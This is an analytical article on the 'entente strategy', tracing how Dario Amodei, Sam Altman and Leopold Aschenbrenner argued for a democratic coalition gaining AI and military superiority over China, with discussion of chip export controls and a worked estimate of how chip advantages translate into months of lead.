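# The entente strategy: AI company leaders' case for democratic military superiority through AI

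## What the entente strategy is and the ideas it rests on

The entente strategy is a plan for how democracies should handle the arrival of very capable artificial intelligence. A coalition of democracies would gain a lead in AI, use that lead to become militarily superior, and share AI's benefits with countries that support the coalition. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, proposed it in October 2024 in *Machines of Loving Grace*, a long essay about the good that AI could do. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, had argued in the *Washington Post* a few months earlier that a US-led coalition should keep AI in democratic hands, though he said much less about military force.

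In Amodei's plan, the coalition first secures its own supply of advanced chips and blocks or delays its rivals' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It then scales up AI quickly to get ahead, even if only temporarily, and turns that lead into military superiority, which Amodei calls the stick. As the carrot, it offers a share of AI's benefits to countries that back it, which widens its circle of supporters. The remaining rivals end up isolated and facing a stronger opponent, so they are better off accepting the same bargain than continuing to compete.

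The coalition could in principle carry out the first four steps itself, but the fifth is a prediction about what other governments will choose. Amodei names no rival in the passage, but China is clearly the main one. He has just written that American policymakers were wrong to expect trade to liberalise China and that a second Cold War seems to be coming. He hopes for an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union fell, and calls the whole scheme his "current guess".

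Amodei expects AI to improve health and reduce poverty more or less by its nature, but he sees no such tendency in favour of democracy or peace. If anything, he fears AI will help autocrats, because it is likely to make the propaganda and surveillance they depend on more effective. He therefore thinks people must work to secure a democratic outcome, and that democracies can do this only if they have the upper hand when the technology arrives. He wants them to use that advantage to keep autocracies from overpowering them and to prevent human rights abuses inside autocracies. The second aim is much more ambitious, and a purely defensive alliance would not achieve it.

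### The name

*Entente* is French for an understanding. Historians use the word for the ties between Britain, France and Russia before 1914. France and Russia became allies in the 1890s, and Britain settled its colonial quarrels with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907. The three powers faced Germany, Austria-Hungary and (on paper) Italy. Amodei does not explain why the word fits. It suits a coalition of democracies only loosely, since tsarist Russia was an autocracy. It is also an awkward name for a strategy he presents under the heading "Peace and governance", because the rivalry between the two blocs ended in the First World War. A critic in Current Affairs, an American magazine of politics and culture, wrote that people with some historical awareness might shudder at the term.

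In a footnote, Amodei cites as his source a forthcoming paper titled "Entente strategy" from RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on defence. He says the paper "lays out roughly the strategy I describe". Two years later, RAND doesn't seem to have published a paper with that title, so what it proposed and how closely Amodei followed it are unknown. The MIT physicist Max Tegmark, who thinks a race for the lead would end with humans losing control of AI, also links the word "entente" to RAND, but in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) he quotes only Amodei. He adds that other people privately call the same strategy "hegemony" or "crush China".

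RAND researchers have since published on related questions without settling on an entente doctrine. Harold (2025), in *The Republic of Korea Is a Key Partner for the United States*, comes fairly close to one for a single ally. He recommends that Washington and Seoul keep Chinese AI firms out of their markets, restrict or cut off China's access to advanced AI inputs, and cooperate more on military AI. Mazarr and Agachi (2025), in *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, describe six archetypal strategies without choosing one. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to avoid disaster on the way to advanced AI, whatever course the technology takes. They say outright that their strategy is not a plan for winning the race or slowing it. Because these positions vary so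 much, it is safer to attribute the entente strategy to Amodei than to RAND.

Two months after Amodei's essay, the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, published a plan closer to his. *Defense Against The AI Dark Arts* (2024) calls for the United States to work with allies to "secure democratic advantage" in the most advanced AI. It proposes three overlapping circles of cooperation, one for the core members of a defensive coalition, one for countries that produce AI, and one for everybody worried about the risks. Its stated agenda is defensive, though, and Amodei's goes further. *Agile Alliances* (2020), from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, had already proposed the general idea of allied democracies shaping AI together.

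### Powerful AI and the chips behind it

Most people in the field use the term AGI, artificial general intelligence, to mean roughly AI that can do any mental task a person can. Amodei finds the term imprecise and full of science-fiction baggage, so he writes "powerful AI" instead. He means a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and can do whatever a person can do through a computer, from writing software to ordering materials and directing experiments. It can work alone on tasks that take days or weeks, asking for clarification when it needs to. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment.

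The number and speed of AI copies matter to the strategy as much as their intelligence. Under Amodei's definition of powerful AI, the hardware used to train a model can later run millions of copies of it, each taking in information and acting at 10 to 100 times human speed. The copies can work separately or together. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In 2024 he thought it could come as early as 2026. In January 2026 he repeated the definition in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a companion essay on AI's risks, and wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, or considerably further.

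Training and running such models takes compute, or processing power. This comes from specialised chips that very few companies can supply. Nvidia, an American firm, designs most of the leading ones, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. To print the finest circuit patterns on silicon, TSMC needs lithography machines from ASML in the Netherlands, the only company that makes the most advanced type. The strategy's first step, denying chips to China, is plausible because there are so few suppliers and all three of these firms are in the United States or places friendly to it.

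The same geography means that the United States needs help. RAND's *Japan Is a Critical Partner for U.S. in AI Competition with China* (2025) argues for the alliance partly on the grounds that partners such as Japan control key inputs to the AI supply chain. Data centres also need land, electricity and capital, and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) argues that no single democracy, including the United States, can build the world's AI infrastructure alone. The United States nevertheless has about 75 per cent of global AI compute, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), which puts expected spending on AI infrastructure in 2025 at over $300 billion by US companies and nearly $100 billion by China.

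Governments deny chips to a rival through export controls, which restrict the sale of particular goods to named countries, usually by requiring a licence. The United States has applied such controls to advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment bound for China since October 2022. The controls also have drawbacks for the side that imposes them. Giambertoni (2026), in *The Transatlantic Artificial Intelligence Calculus*, considers the controls on ASML's sales to China necessary but points out that they put pressure on the revenue that funds research benefiting American AI hardware.

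The supply-chain coalition that Amodei takes as his starting point is still largely unbuilt, though a version of it exists in Pax Silica, a US-led initiative to prevent China from controlling parts of the AI supply chain. Sweden and Greece have signed up, but the European Union is not taking part, according to *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (2026) from CERRE, a European think tank on regulation. CERRE judges a grand transatlantic agreement on AI unfeasible for now and thinks a "club" of the EU, the United States and like-minded democracies might do better in future.

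The strategy aims to give democracies a lead, which people in this debate measure as the number of months by which one side's best model is ahead of the other's. How much a few months matter depends partly on recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems help build better AI systems and each advance speeds up the next. In 2024 Amodei expected this process to happen but to matter less than readers might imagine. By January 2026 he was giving it more emphasis, writing that AI already sped up Anthropic's own work substantially and that one generation of AI might be only a year or two from building the next by itself.

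### Deterrence, compellence and the number of powers

Political scientists distinguish two kinds of threat, and the entente strategy involves both. Deterrence uses a threat to keep another state from acting, such as a warning that crossing a border will mean war. Compellence, a term the economist Thomas Schelling introduced in the 1960s, uses a threat to make a state change what it is already doing, such as a warning to leave a territory or be attacked. *Grand Strategy* (2025), a primer from the Washington think tank Defense Priorities, distinguishes the two by whether they maintain the status quo, as deterrence does, or seek to alter it, as compellence does.

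Amodei is describing deterrence when he writes that democracies should be strong enough to stop autocracies from conquering or sabotaging them. But he also wants the rivals to "give up competing with democracies". They are already competing, so using a threat to make them stop is compellence, even if it comes with a generous reward. Someone could accept the first aim and reject the second.

The words unipolar and bipolar come from the same discipline. A unipolar world has one dominant power, as after the Soviet collapse, and a bipolar world has two, as during the Cold War. Amodei applied the terms to AI in a January 2025 essay on export controls. He used unipolar for a world where only the United States and its allies have powerful AI, and bipolar for one where China has it too. The single "pole" is therefore a group of countries that may disagree about many things.

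The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative uses the word "bipolar" differently, to describe today's AI landscape, which the United States and China dominate. It urges the countries in between, or "bridge powers", to develop advanced AI together before their dependence deepens, and cites the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus as precedents. These are among the countries that the entente would hope to win over with incentives, which they would need less if they followed the Oxford proposal.

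### Two company heads and their audience

Before he started Anthropic, Amodei worked at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, and then at OpenAI. The host of his Council on Foreign Relations interview introduced Anthropic as a "mission-first public benefit corporation". A public benefit corporation has a legal duty to weigh a public purpose alongside profit. Anthropic sells access to its Claude models, which businesses use heavily for programming. Altman's OpenAI sells ChatGPT and the models behind it. Both companies are frontier labs, which train the most capable AI models of their time.

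Neither man is an expert on diplomacy or war. Amodei says that specialists in international relations and other fields could write a much better version of his essay, and he offers it as a "starting prompt" for them. The essay still matters to policy, mainly because the plan cannot work without companies like his. They own the models that a coalition would depend on, and Amodei writes that the strategy requires close cooperation between private AI firms and democratic governments.

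Some of that cooperation has begun. Chatham House (2026) describes commercial AI firms as increasingly embedded in national security and defence, a trend it calls "patriotic tech", and warns that this could create a powerful tech-military complex. The Decoder, a German AI news site, reported in early 2026 that Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract and a partnership with Palantir, which sells data software to governments. Amodei also gets attention that few foreign-policy writers do. Axios had his 38-page second essay before publication, and its column on power in Washington, *Behind the Curtain* (2026), presented the essay as a warning to the world.

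The AI company leaders who argue for the entente strategy have a commercial interest in it. Scaling quickly is a step in the strategy and also how a frontier lab stays in business, and chip controls on China hold back Chinese labs that compete with American ones. Tegmark declines to discuss the leaders' motives, except to remark that industries from tobacco to oil have produced creative arguments against regulation. The Decoder notes that critics accuse Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition. This commercial interest is a reason to ask for better evidence than a company head's word, though it doesn't make the strategy wrong.

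Belief in a lasting American lead was common in Washington. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026), by Rhodium Group, an economic research firm with a focus on China, describes a conviction there that the United States could "lock in" its advantage through chip design, cloud infrastructure and frontier innovation. The firm regards this as hubris. It is hard to tell how much the essays contributed to the conviction and how much they merely echoed it.

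### The military assumption

From the third step onwards, the strategy depends on the assumption that a lead in AI can give a military edge large enough that a rival would yield rather than resist. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei speaks of "robust military superiority" without describing the weapons or operations that would produce it. Elsewhere in the essay he lists limits on what intelligence can achieve, such as slow physical experiments, missing data and the difficulty of building hardware, but he works through how they apply only for biology and not for war.

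Amodei comes closer to an argument in the second essay, where he asks the reader to imagine 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel laureate and thinking ten times as fast as other humans, who appear somewhere in the world around 2027. He asks whether such a country could dominate the world militarily through better weapons, cyber operations, influence campaigns or manufacturing, and answers that it would have "a fairly good shot" at taking over if it chose to. But the thought experiment concerns AI systems that act for themselves, whereas a coalition's armed forces would have to use AI through existing commands, factories and budgets. A mathematical study of the AGI race from RAND treats the advantage of reaching AGI first only as a perceived benefit, which governments weigh against perceived risks.

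## What Amodei and Altman wrote, text by text

In "Who will control the future of AI?", his July 2024 op-ed in the *Washington Post*, Altman asks for a lead in AI and a coalition to keep it, but not for military superiority. Amodei asked for military superiority less than three months later. The difference is easy to miss because both men write that democracies must stay ahead of autocracies.

### Altman's op-ed

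Altman describes two possible futures. In one, the United States and its allies spread AI and its benefits around the world. In the other, governments or movements that don't share their values use AI to entrench and extend their power. "There is no third option," he writes (quoted in Ma, 2024, *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’*, Fortune). To show that rivals take the contest seriously, he cites China's plan to lead in AI by 2030 and Vladimir Putin's remark that the winner of the AI race will rule the world. He thinks the United States is ahead but its lead is far from guaranteed, because authoritarian governments will spend enormous sums to overtake it.

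Altman's longer quotations in Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* describe what he fears from an authoritarian lead. Such regimes would force companies to hand over user data, find new ways to spy on their own citizens, and build cyberweapons to use against other countries. They would also keep AI's medical, scientific and educational benefits to themselves in order to stay in power. Altman doesn't discuss what the coalition should do to its rivals if it had the lead.

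His four steps are mostly about industry and trade:

- **Security.** AI companies and the government should develop defences that stop hackers from stealing training data and model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model.
- **Infrastructure.** The country needs far more data centres and power plants. Altman's precedent is the early laying of fibre-optic and coaxial cable, which he credits with keeping America at the centre of the digital revolution for decades.
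- **Commercial diplomacy.** Washington should make clear how it will apply export controls and foreign investment rules, including which chips, training data and code may sit in data centres abroad.
- **Global norms.** The world needs a body to set rules for AI. Altman suggests two models, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and ICANN, the organisation that the US government set up in 1998 to standardise how people navigate the internet.

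The IAEA is an odd example for Altman to choose, since he sees no third option. The Soviet Union was a founding member, and the agency functioned throughout the Cold War because both blocs belonged to it. Altman also accepts in the op-ed that setting norms will require continuing dialogue with China, so the two futures he describes are less separate than his opening suggests.

He hedges very little. The main question he leaves open is which decision-making body is the right one. In an interview with Axios, he said that the democratic world needs "to win here", but he didn't define winning, which could mean anything from selling the most popular models to dominating every other state.

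### The governance section of "Machines of Loving Grace"

Amodei sets out the entente strategy in only a few sentences, most of which *The Hopium Wars* reproduces. He explicitly names "robust military superiority" as an aim.

Countries outside the coalition would also get AI's benefits in exchange for supporting its "strategy to promote democracy", so a government that accepts joins a political programme as well as a trade arrangement. Amodei compares the offer to Atoms for Peace, the programme President Eisenhower launched in 1953 to share civilian nuclear technology. The last holdouts must stop competing or face "a superior foe", whereas Altman's op-ed sets out no such terms.

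After the international plan, Amodei turns to the struggle between democracy and autocracy inside each country, where he is more hopeful. He sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy, but thinks it may do so everywhere if democracies control the most powerful AI. Democratic governments could use their better AI to counter propaganda from autocracies. They might also be able to supply information and AI services through channels that autocracies lack the technical ability to block or monitor. He sees a good chance that free information undermines authoritarian rule where governments can't censor it, and he adds that uncensored AI could give individuals powerful tools against repressive governments.

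This part of the essay makes the bargain harder for the Chinese government to accept, because it would know that the people offering it AI's benefits if it stopped competing also hoped to get around its censors and weaken its hold on power. Amodei doesn't discuss how the two plans affect each other.

Two early readers disagreed about the information plan. Corr (2025), in *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China*, welcomed it as a peaceful route to Chinese democracy and urged the G7 and NATO to set up a joint task force within months. He also made Amodei's bargain more concrete by proposing that China receive AI-enhanced civilian goods and services only if it stopped its aggression against Taiwan, Japan and India and in the South China Sea. North (2025), commenting on extracts from the essay, saw no obvious way for Western AI to subvert an authoritarian state. He pointed out that controlling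 information starts with controlling the airwaves and people's handsets, which authoritarians seem quite good at. The objection is fair, because Amodei relies on unspecified future technology to get past the censors.

Amodei hedges often in the essay, but nearly always about whether the plan would work, and he expresses no such doubts about the aim itself. He writes that democracies "may be able to" turn their superiority into a durable advantage, and that this "could optimistically lead" to the eternal 1991. According to North, Amodei admits near the end that he doesn't know whether the world he describes is realistic.

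### Aschenbrenner's version

*Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, proposes offering autocracies AI's benefits in exchange for peace. Corr mistakenly believed that nobody had published this idea before October 2024. The essays discuss where AI is heading and what the American government should do about it, and they are the work closest to Amodei's plan.

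*The Hopium Wars* quotes Aschenbrenner's argument that AGI by 2027 is "strikingly plausible". He expects AI systems to take over AI research soon afterwards and produce superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He thinks a lead of even a year or two at that point could decide a war. His main historical example is the Gulf War of 1991, in which a technologically superior American-led coalition destroyed much of Iraq's army and lost very few soldiers. That war shows that a technological gap can be decisive in battle, but the gap had built up over decades, so Aschenbrenner must also assume that superintelligence would compress decades of military progress into a year or two.

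He proposes two rings of allies. Close democratic partners such as Britain, Japan and South Korea would help build superintelligence, much as Britain and the United States agreed in 1943 to work together on the atomic bomb. A wider ring, which could include non-democracies, would share the peaceful benefits if its members agreed not to build superintelligence. Like Amodei, he cites Atoms for Peace. Once it was clear that the United States would win, it would also offer China a share of the benefits and promise not to interfere in China's internal affairs, in return for China accepting rules on safety and on the spread of superintelligence.

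Aschenbrenner and Amodei differ most over whether to promise non-interference. Aschenbrenner would let the Chinese Communist Party keep its political system if it gave up the race. Amodei wants democracies to prevent human rights abuses inside autocracies and hopes that free information will undermine their governments. A rival is more likely to accept Aschenbrenner's offer, but it would do less for the people Amodei wants to protect. They also disagree about who should build the technology. Aschenbrenner expects the US government to take charge of a national project, whereas Amodei envisions private companies working closely with democratic governments.

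Tegmark names both Amodei and Aschenbrenner as pushing the entente strategy. He mentions Altman in the same post, but only for his views on when AGI will arrive and how dangerous it is.

### Chips, benefits and country tiers in 2025

In January 2025, shortly before Donald Trump returned to office, Amodei published an op-ed in the *Wall Street Journal* with Matt Pottinger, who had been deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. OODA Loop's *Anthropic’s CEO says DeepSeek shows US export rules are working* describes it as a case for stronger export controls, the part of the 2024 plan that a new administration could act on immediately. In a passage that Amodei later quoted, he and Pottinger wrote that Huawei's best AI chips were substantially less capable than Nvidia's and that China might not be able to make enough of them. The case for controls depends on that claim, because if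 China could make equally good chips in large numbers, refusing to sell it American ones would mostly cost Nvidia money.

A few weeks later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap model that came close to American ones on some tasks. Many people took it as a sign that export controls had failed, but Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that they mattered more than ever. Most of the essay is about training costs and chip counts, but he also makes an argument he had not made in 2024 for why democracies shouldn't settle for parity.

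Amodei thinks a bipolar world might not stay balanced even if American and Chinese models were equally good. China could probably direct more talent, money and attention to military uses of AI, and it already has a large industrial base, so it might take a commanding lead "not just for AI but for everything". "Machines of Loving Grace" had called for superiority without explaining why a balance of power wouldn't be enough, and this argument provides an explanation. He gives little evidence for it, saying only that it "seems likely" that China could concentrate its resources in this way, and he doesn't consider whether the United States would respond by doing the same.

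Amodei is more cautious about the unipolar world. He writes that it would exist "at least temporarily", that it is unclear whether it would last, and that there is "at least the possibility" of a temporary lead becoming a durable one. The closest the essay comes to naming an end state is Amodei's suggestion that the United States and its allies might then take a commanding and long-lasting lead on the world stage.

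In a footnote Amodei adds that the goal is to keep China and other authoritarian countries from gaining military dominance, not to deny them the immense benefits of AI in science, medicine and quality of life. "Everyone should be able to benefit from AI," he writes. That is hard to reconcile with the essay he had published three months earlier, in which adversaries receive the benefits as a reward for giving up the competition. If China is going to get the medicines anyway, the coalition can't use them as an incentive. Amodei may only have meant that nobody should withhold cures for political reasons, but then the coalition would need something else to bargain with. ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, interviewed him soon afterwards and listed the tension between export controls and a belief in AI's broad benefits among the topics.

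Anthropic also took Amodei's position in its statement on the AI Action Summit that France hosted in February 2025. It listed "the need for democracies to keep the lead" first among the subjects it wanted the next summit to focus on. It also wrote that something like powerful AI could arrive in 2026 or 2027 and would almost certainly arrive no later than 2030.

OpenAI's 2025 submissions to the US government followed Altman's op-ed quite closely. In March, the company responded to the White House's call for ideas for a national AI plan by proposing to sort countries into export tiers. Countries that committed to democratic principles for AI would get the easiest access to American technology, those with a record of letting restricted chips leak to China would face tighter conditions, and China and a few states aligned with it would get nothing. In October, OpenAI wrote to the White House again,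 mainly about electricity, and urged the country to build 100 gigawatts of new generating capacity a year to avoid falling behind China.

These proposals filled in the details of Altman's steps on commercial diplomacy and infrastructure. OpenAI wanted as much of the world as possible to run on American AI, an aim as much commercial as strategic. It didn't ask for a military coalition or suggest terms on which China might move up a tier.

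### Amodei's restatement in January 2026

Amodei returned to the subject in a section of "The Adolescence of Technology" about people who might use AI to seize power. He fears four tools in particular: swarms of fully autonomous weapons, surveillance that can make sense of all the world's electronic communications, propaganda from AI systems that have known a person for years, and an AI strategist he calls a "virtual Bismarck". The Chinese Communist Party is first on his list of those who might misuse these tools, because China is second only to the United States in AI and already runs a high-tech surveillance state. Democracies are second, and he wants limits on their own use of AI.

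This time Amodei makes a different case against parity. He says that nobody can defend against AI-designed drones or cyberattacks without comparably powerful AI, so every countermeasure depends on a balance of power. He gives two reasons for not trusting that balance. The leading power might use its AI to build better AI and extend its lead. And even if the powers stayed level, each could repress its own people with little chance of being overthrown, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. Amodei would regard that outcome as terrible even for a country that was safe from attack.

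His recommendations are blunter than before. He compares selling AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. He wants companies like his to supply AI to the intelligence and defence agencies of the United States and its democratic allies, and he writes that "at some level" the only answer to autocratic threats is to "match and outclass them militarily". A coalition that achieved "predominance in powerful AI" could defend itself, contain autocracies and limit their abuses. He also wants to help democracies use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", which goes well beyond the free flow of information he hoped for in 2024.

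Amodei calls for an international taboo on the worst uses of AI, some of which he would treat as crimes against humanity. He also raises the possibility that powerful AI makes autocracy unacceptable as a form of government, much as the industrial revolution made feudalism unworkable. He presents this as a stronger version of his position but does not quite adopt it.

In this section of the essay, Amodei offers autocracies no share of AI's benefits for backing down. He describes himself as a sceptic about most kinds of international cooperation on AI, with biological weapons as a possible exception. The blogger Zvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, found the essay "entirely consistent" with Amodei's earlier statements and work. That is true of the coalition, the chips and the military aim, but the 2024 essay offered rivals a way out of the confrontation, and this one gives them much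 less reason to look for one.

### The coalition's terms in June 2026

The offer appeared again five months later in Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which covers five areas of policy and ends with geopolitics, under the heading "Securing leadership by democracies". Three months after that, he called on the industry to slow down in "We Must Pace the Frontier".

He now says more about where the military advantage would come from. He imagines a virtual country of 100 million geniuses and assigns 10 million each to military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research, intelligence work and general science. If a nation with powerful AI fought one that had none or was three years behind, he writes, the fight could be like Second World War marines against medieval swordsmen.

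The three-year figure is useful because it quantifies Amodei's claim, but he leaves a lot out. In 2024 he wanted an advantage even if only a temporary one, yet he doesn't say how much a lead of three or six months would help on a battlefield. He also doesn't explain how 10 million AI experts on drone manufacture would overcome a shortage of factories or explosives.

Amodei then lists what coalition members would do together while each remained sovereign. They would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely and deny them to adversaries. They would coordinate their rules on AI's biological, cyber and autonomy risks, and could harmonise medical approvals so that new drugs reached people sooner. They would defend one another and work together to secure enough cyberdefences, drones and classified computing power. They would cooperate on economic policy if AI destroyed jobs, and they would have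 to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it at home.

Membership would start with democracies, which he expects to join readily, and extend to "countries that are less naturally aligned" if they were willing to meet the standards. Ideally the whole world would eventually join. If it didn't, democracies would still be in the strongest position to "contain and outcompete" the regimes that stayed committed to repression.

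So China could in principle become a member, which makes this the most open version of the offer that Amodei has published. It may also be the most demanding for Beijing. In 2024 the condition was to stop competing with democracies, which might have meant accepting a smaller role abroad. The 2026 conditions include giving up AI-powered repression at home. Amodei had written in January that an AI-enabled totalitarian state might be the default outcome in China, which suggests that the party is likely to want that capability very much.

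He no longer uses the phrase "military superiority". He writes of "mutual defense" and says that staying outside should become less and less attractive. The marines and the swordsmen suggest that he has kept the military aim, but the pressure on outsiders now comes more from exclusion and less from an explicit threat. The people he thanks for comments on drafts include Jason Matheny, who became head of RAND in 2022, so he was still in touch with the organisation whose unpublished paper he had cited in 2024.

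### Where the authors part ways

| Text | Is military superiority an aim? | Who belongs to the coalition | What rivals are offered | End state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | Yes | Close democratic allies, then a wider ring that may include non-democracies | Benefits and non-interference, if they accept limits on superintelligence | A stable order with rules against the spread of superintelligence |
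| Altman, July 2024 | No | The United States as leader, with allied nations | Dialogue on norms, but no bargain | A more democratic world, shaped by "democratic AI" |
| Amodei, October 2024 | Yes | Democracies, then countries that support their strategy | All the benefits, if they stop competing | "Eternal 1991" |
| Amodei, January 2025 | The stated goal is to prevent China's military dominance | The United States and its allies | Benefits for everyone, with no terms attached | A commanding and perhaps lasting lead |
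| OpenAI, March 2025 | No | Countries that commit to democratic principles for AI | Nothing for China | Worldwide use of American AI |
| Amodei, January 2026 | Yes | The United States and its democratic allies | Nothing specific | Containment of autocracies and a taboo on AI-enabled repression |
| Amodei, June 2026 | Implied by his examples, but he writes of mutual defence | Democracies first, then any country that meets the standards | Membership, if they reject AI-powered repression | The whole world inside, or the remaining repressive regimes contained |

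Altman's position is easier to defend than Amodei's, mostly because he commits himself to less. Someone who doubts that an AI lead can win wars could still agree that American data centres need better security and that democracies should set the rules for AI. But Altman gets this advantage by leaving out the hardest question, which is what the coalition would do if a rival refused to accept second place.

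Altman didn't ask for military superiority in the *Washington Post* op-ed, but his silence about force doesn't prove that he opposes it. A few weeks earlier, as Ma notes, OpenAI had announced that Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, would join its board's new safety and security committee.

Amodei addresses what China would get for giving way, a question Altman avoids, but his answer has kept changing. He first offered China all of AI's benefits if it stopped competing, then benefits for everyone, then nothing in particular, and most recently membership in the coalition on terms that would require political change in China. In all of these texts he wants to keep advanced chips from China, and since January 2025 he has argued that parity with China would be unsafe.

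## How a lead in chips is meant to become a lasting lead in AI

Amodei's case for withholding chips from China still follows the reasoning of his January 2025 essay on DeepSeek. He argues that a side with far more chips will have better AI for a while, and that this lead might last because AI can help build better AI. He defends the first claim at length but covers the second in about a sentence.

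### Why cheaper training hasn't meant fewer chips

Amodei starts from scaling laws, the regular improvement in a model's performance as its developer scales up training. In his made-up example, a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20 per cent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40 per cent and a $100 million model solves 60 per cent. He thinks companies will pay for these tenfold increases because one may raise a model from the skill of an undergraduate to that of someone with a PhD.

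Researchers keep finding ways to get the same result for less money. An idea that doubles efficiency lets a company reach 40 per cent for $5 million instead of $10 million. According to Amodei, every frontier lab regularly finds small efficiency gains of about 1.2 times, sometimes finds gains of about 2 times, and occasionally finds one of about 10 times. In 2020 his team estimated that better algorithms alone cut costs by a factor of about 1.68 a year. His guess for early 2025 was a factor of 4, which seems to include better hardware too.

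Amodei says that no AI company simply keeps the savings from efficiency gains, because a smarter model is worth so much more than a cheaper one of the same quality. Companies put the savings into training a better model, and then spend more on top. If he is right, each efficiency gain makes a chip more useful, so losing access to chips hurts more as the field advances. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) supports his claim about spending, citing an estimate that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, a period in which efficiency was also rising.

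Amodei then checks whether DeepSeek had beaten the trend. The model to look at is DeepSeek-V3, on which the company built R1, and which it said had cost about $6 million to train. The American models he compares it with were up to a year older. If costs fall by a factor of 4 a year, a model as good as those should by then have cost about a quarter as much. V3 was also weaker, by a factor that he puts at 2 on the scaling curve, which means that the American developers could have matched it with half the compute they used. The two factors multiply:

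4 (a year of falling costs) × 2 (a weaker model) = 8

So a cost eight times lower would have been normal. Anthropic had spent a few tens of millions of dollars on its comparable model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the true figure was $40 million, for example, DeepSeek's cost was a little under seven times lower, and V3 was roughly on trend. The difference this time, Amodei writes, was that a Chinese company reached the lower cost first.

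Outsiders can't check this very well, because the yearly factor of 4 and the factor of 2 for the weaker model are both Amodei's guesses, and he doesn't disclose exactly what Sonnet cost. If the factors were 3 and 1.5 instead, the normal discount would be only 4.5-fold, and DeepSeek would have beaten the trend. But the margin would have been modest, far smaller than the gap between $6 million and the billions that some people were comparing it with.

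R1 is harder to fit into an argument about chips. DeepSeek made it by adding a second stage of training, in which the model learns to reason by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. OpenAI had released a model of this type in September 2024, and DeepSeek essentially replicated it within about four months. Amodei argues that several companies could compete because everyone was still spending so little on the second stage that going from $100,000 to $1 million brought huge gains. He expected fewer companies to keep up as spending rose into the hundreds of millions and beyond. This is plausible, but it implies that a chip lead matters least just after someone invents a new method, and R1 is unlikely to be the last such case.

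Amodei forecast that powerful AI would require millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, which he guessed was within a factor of two or three of what the major American labs had. By his account, DeepSeek kept up because it was not yet very short of chips, and it would fall behind once it needed millions of them.

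### What a chip advantage is worth in months

Amodei gives no formula for turning a chip advantage into a lead, but his premises suggest a simple one. Effective compute is the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it, so doubling either one doubles it. Suppose that both sides have equally good algorithms, that the leader has R times as many chips, and that each side's effective compute grows by a factor of g every year. The follower reaches the leader's present level once its own effective compute has grown by a factor of R, which takes

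lag in years = ln(R) / ln(g)

For example, if R = 10 and g = 8, the lag is 2.30 / 2.08 = 1.11 years, or about 13 months. At the same growth rate, a four-month lag corresponds to only a twofold chip advantage, because effective compute grows by the cube root of 8, or a factor of 2, in four months.

A g of 8 is at the low end of what current estimates imply. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year and that algorithmic progress at the frontier adds a further factor of 2.5 to 10 a year, depending on what the estimate counts. Multiplying the two gives a g of about 8 to 33. The table shows the follower's lag in months for several values of g.

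| Yearly growth factor of effective compute (g) | Leader has 2 times the chips | 10 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 20 | 40 |
| 8 | 4 | 13 | 27 |
| 16 | 3 | 10 | 20 |
| 32 | 2.4 | 8 | 16 |

Even a large increase in the leader's chip advantage adds relatively little to the follower's lag. With g at 8, going from twice the follower's chips to a hundred times as many adds less than two years. At this growth rate, the three-year lag in Amodei's comparison of marines and swordsmen would require 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 times the follower's effective compute. The lag stays the same as long as the ratio of chips does, so to keep lengthening it, the coalition has to keep the follower's stock of chips growing more slowly than its own.

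A related problem with treating millions of chips as an entry requirement is that the requirement keeps falling on Amodei's own cost curve. Suppose powerful AI takes 2 million chips in the first year. If costs fall by a factor of 4 a year, it takes 500,000 a year later and 125,000 the year after that. A country stuck at 125,000 chips would be two years late, and Amodei's unipolar world would last for those two years. The delay would be longer if part of that fall in costs comes from newer chips the country can't buy.

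The formula may also underestimate how long the follower needs to catch up, because some efficiency gains only work at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that algorithms have improved much faster for big training runs than for small ones. In the extreme case, a better algorithm is useless without enough compute to exploit it, so the follower can't catch up by developing or copying better algorithms until it has more chips. With 3.3 times more chips each year, it would take 23 months to make up a tenfold disadvantage, instead of 13.

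They also offer another reading of the same evidence. Labs may have found methods that suit large runs because they were doing large runs, and a lab with few chips might look for methods that suit small ones, as academic groups already do. Many people explained DeepSeek's innovations this way, but Amodei rejects that explanation and says export controls were not the main reason for them.

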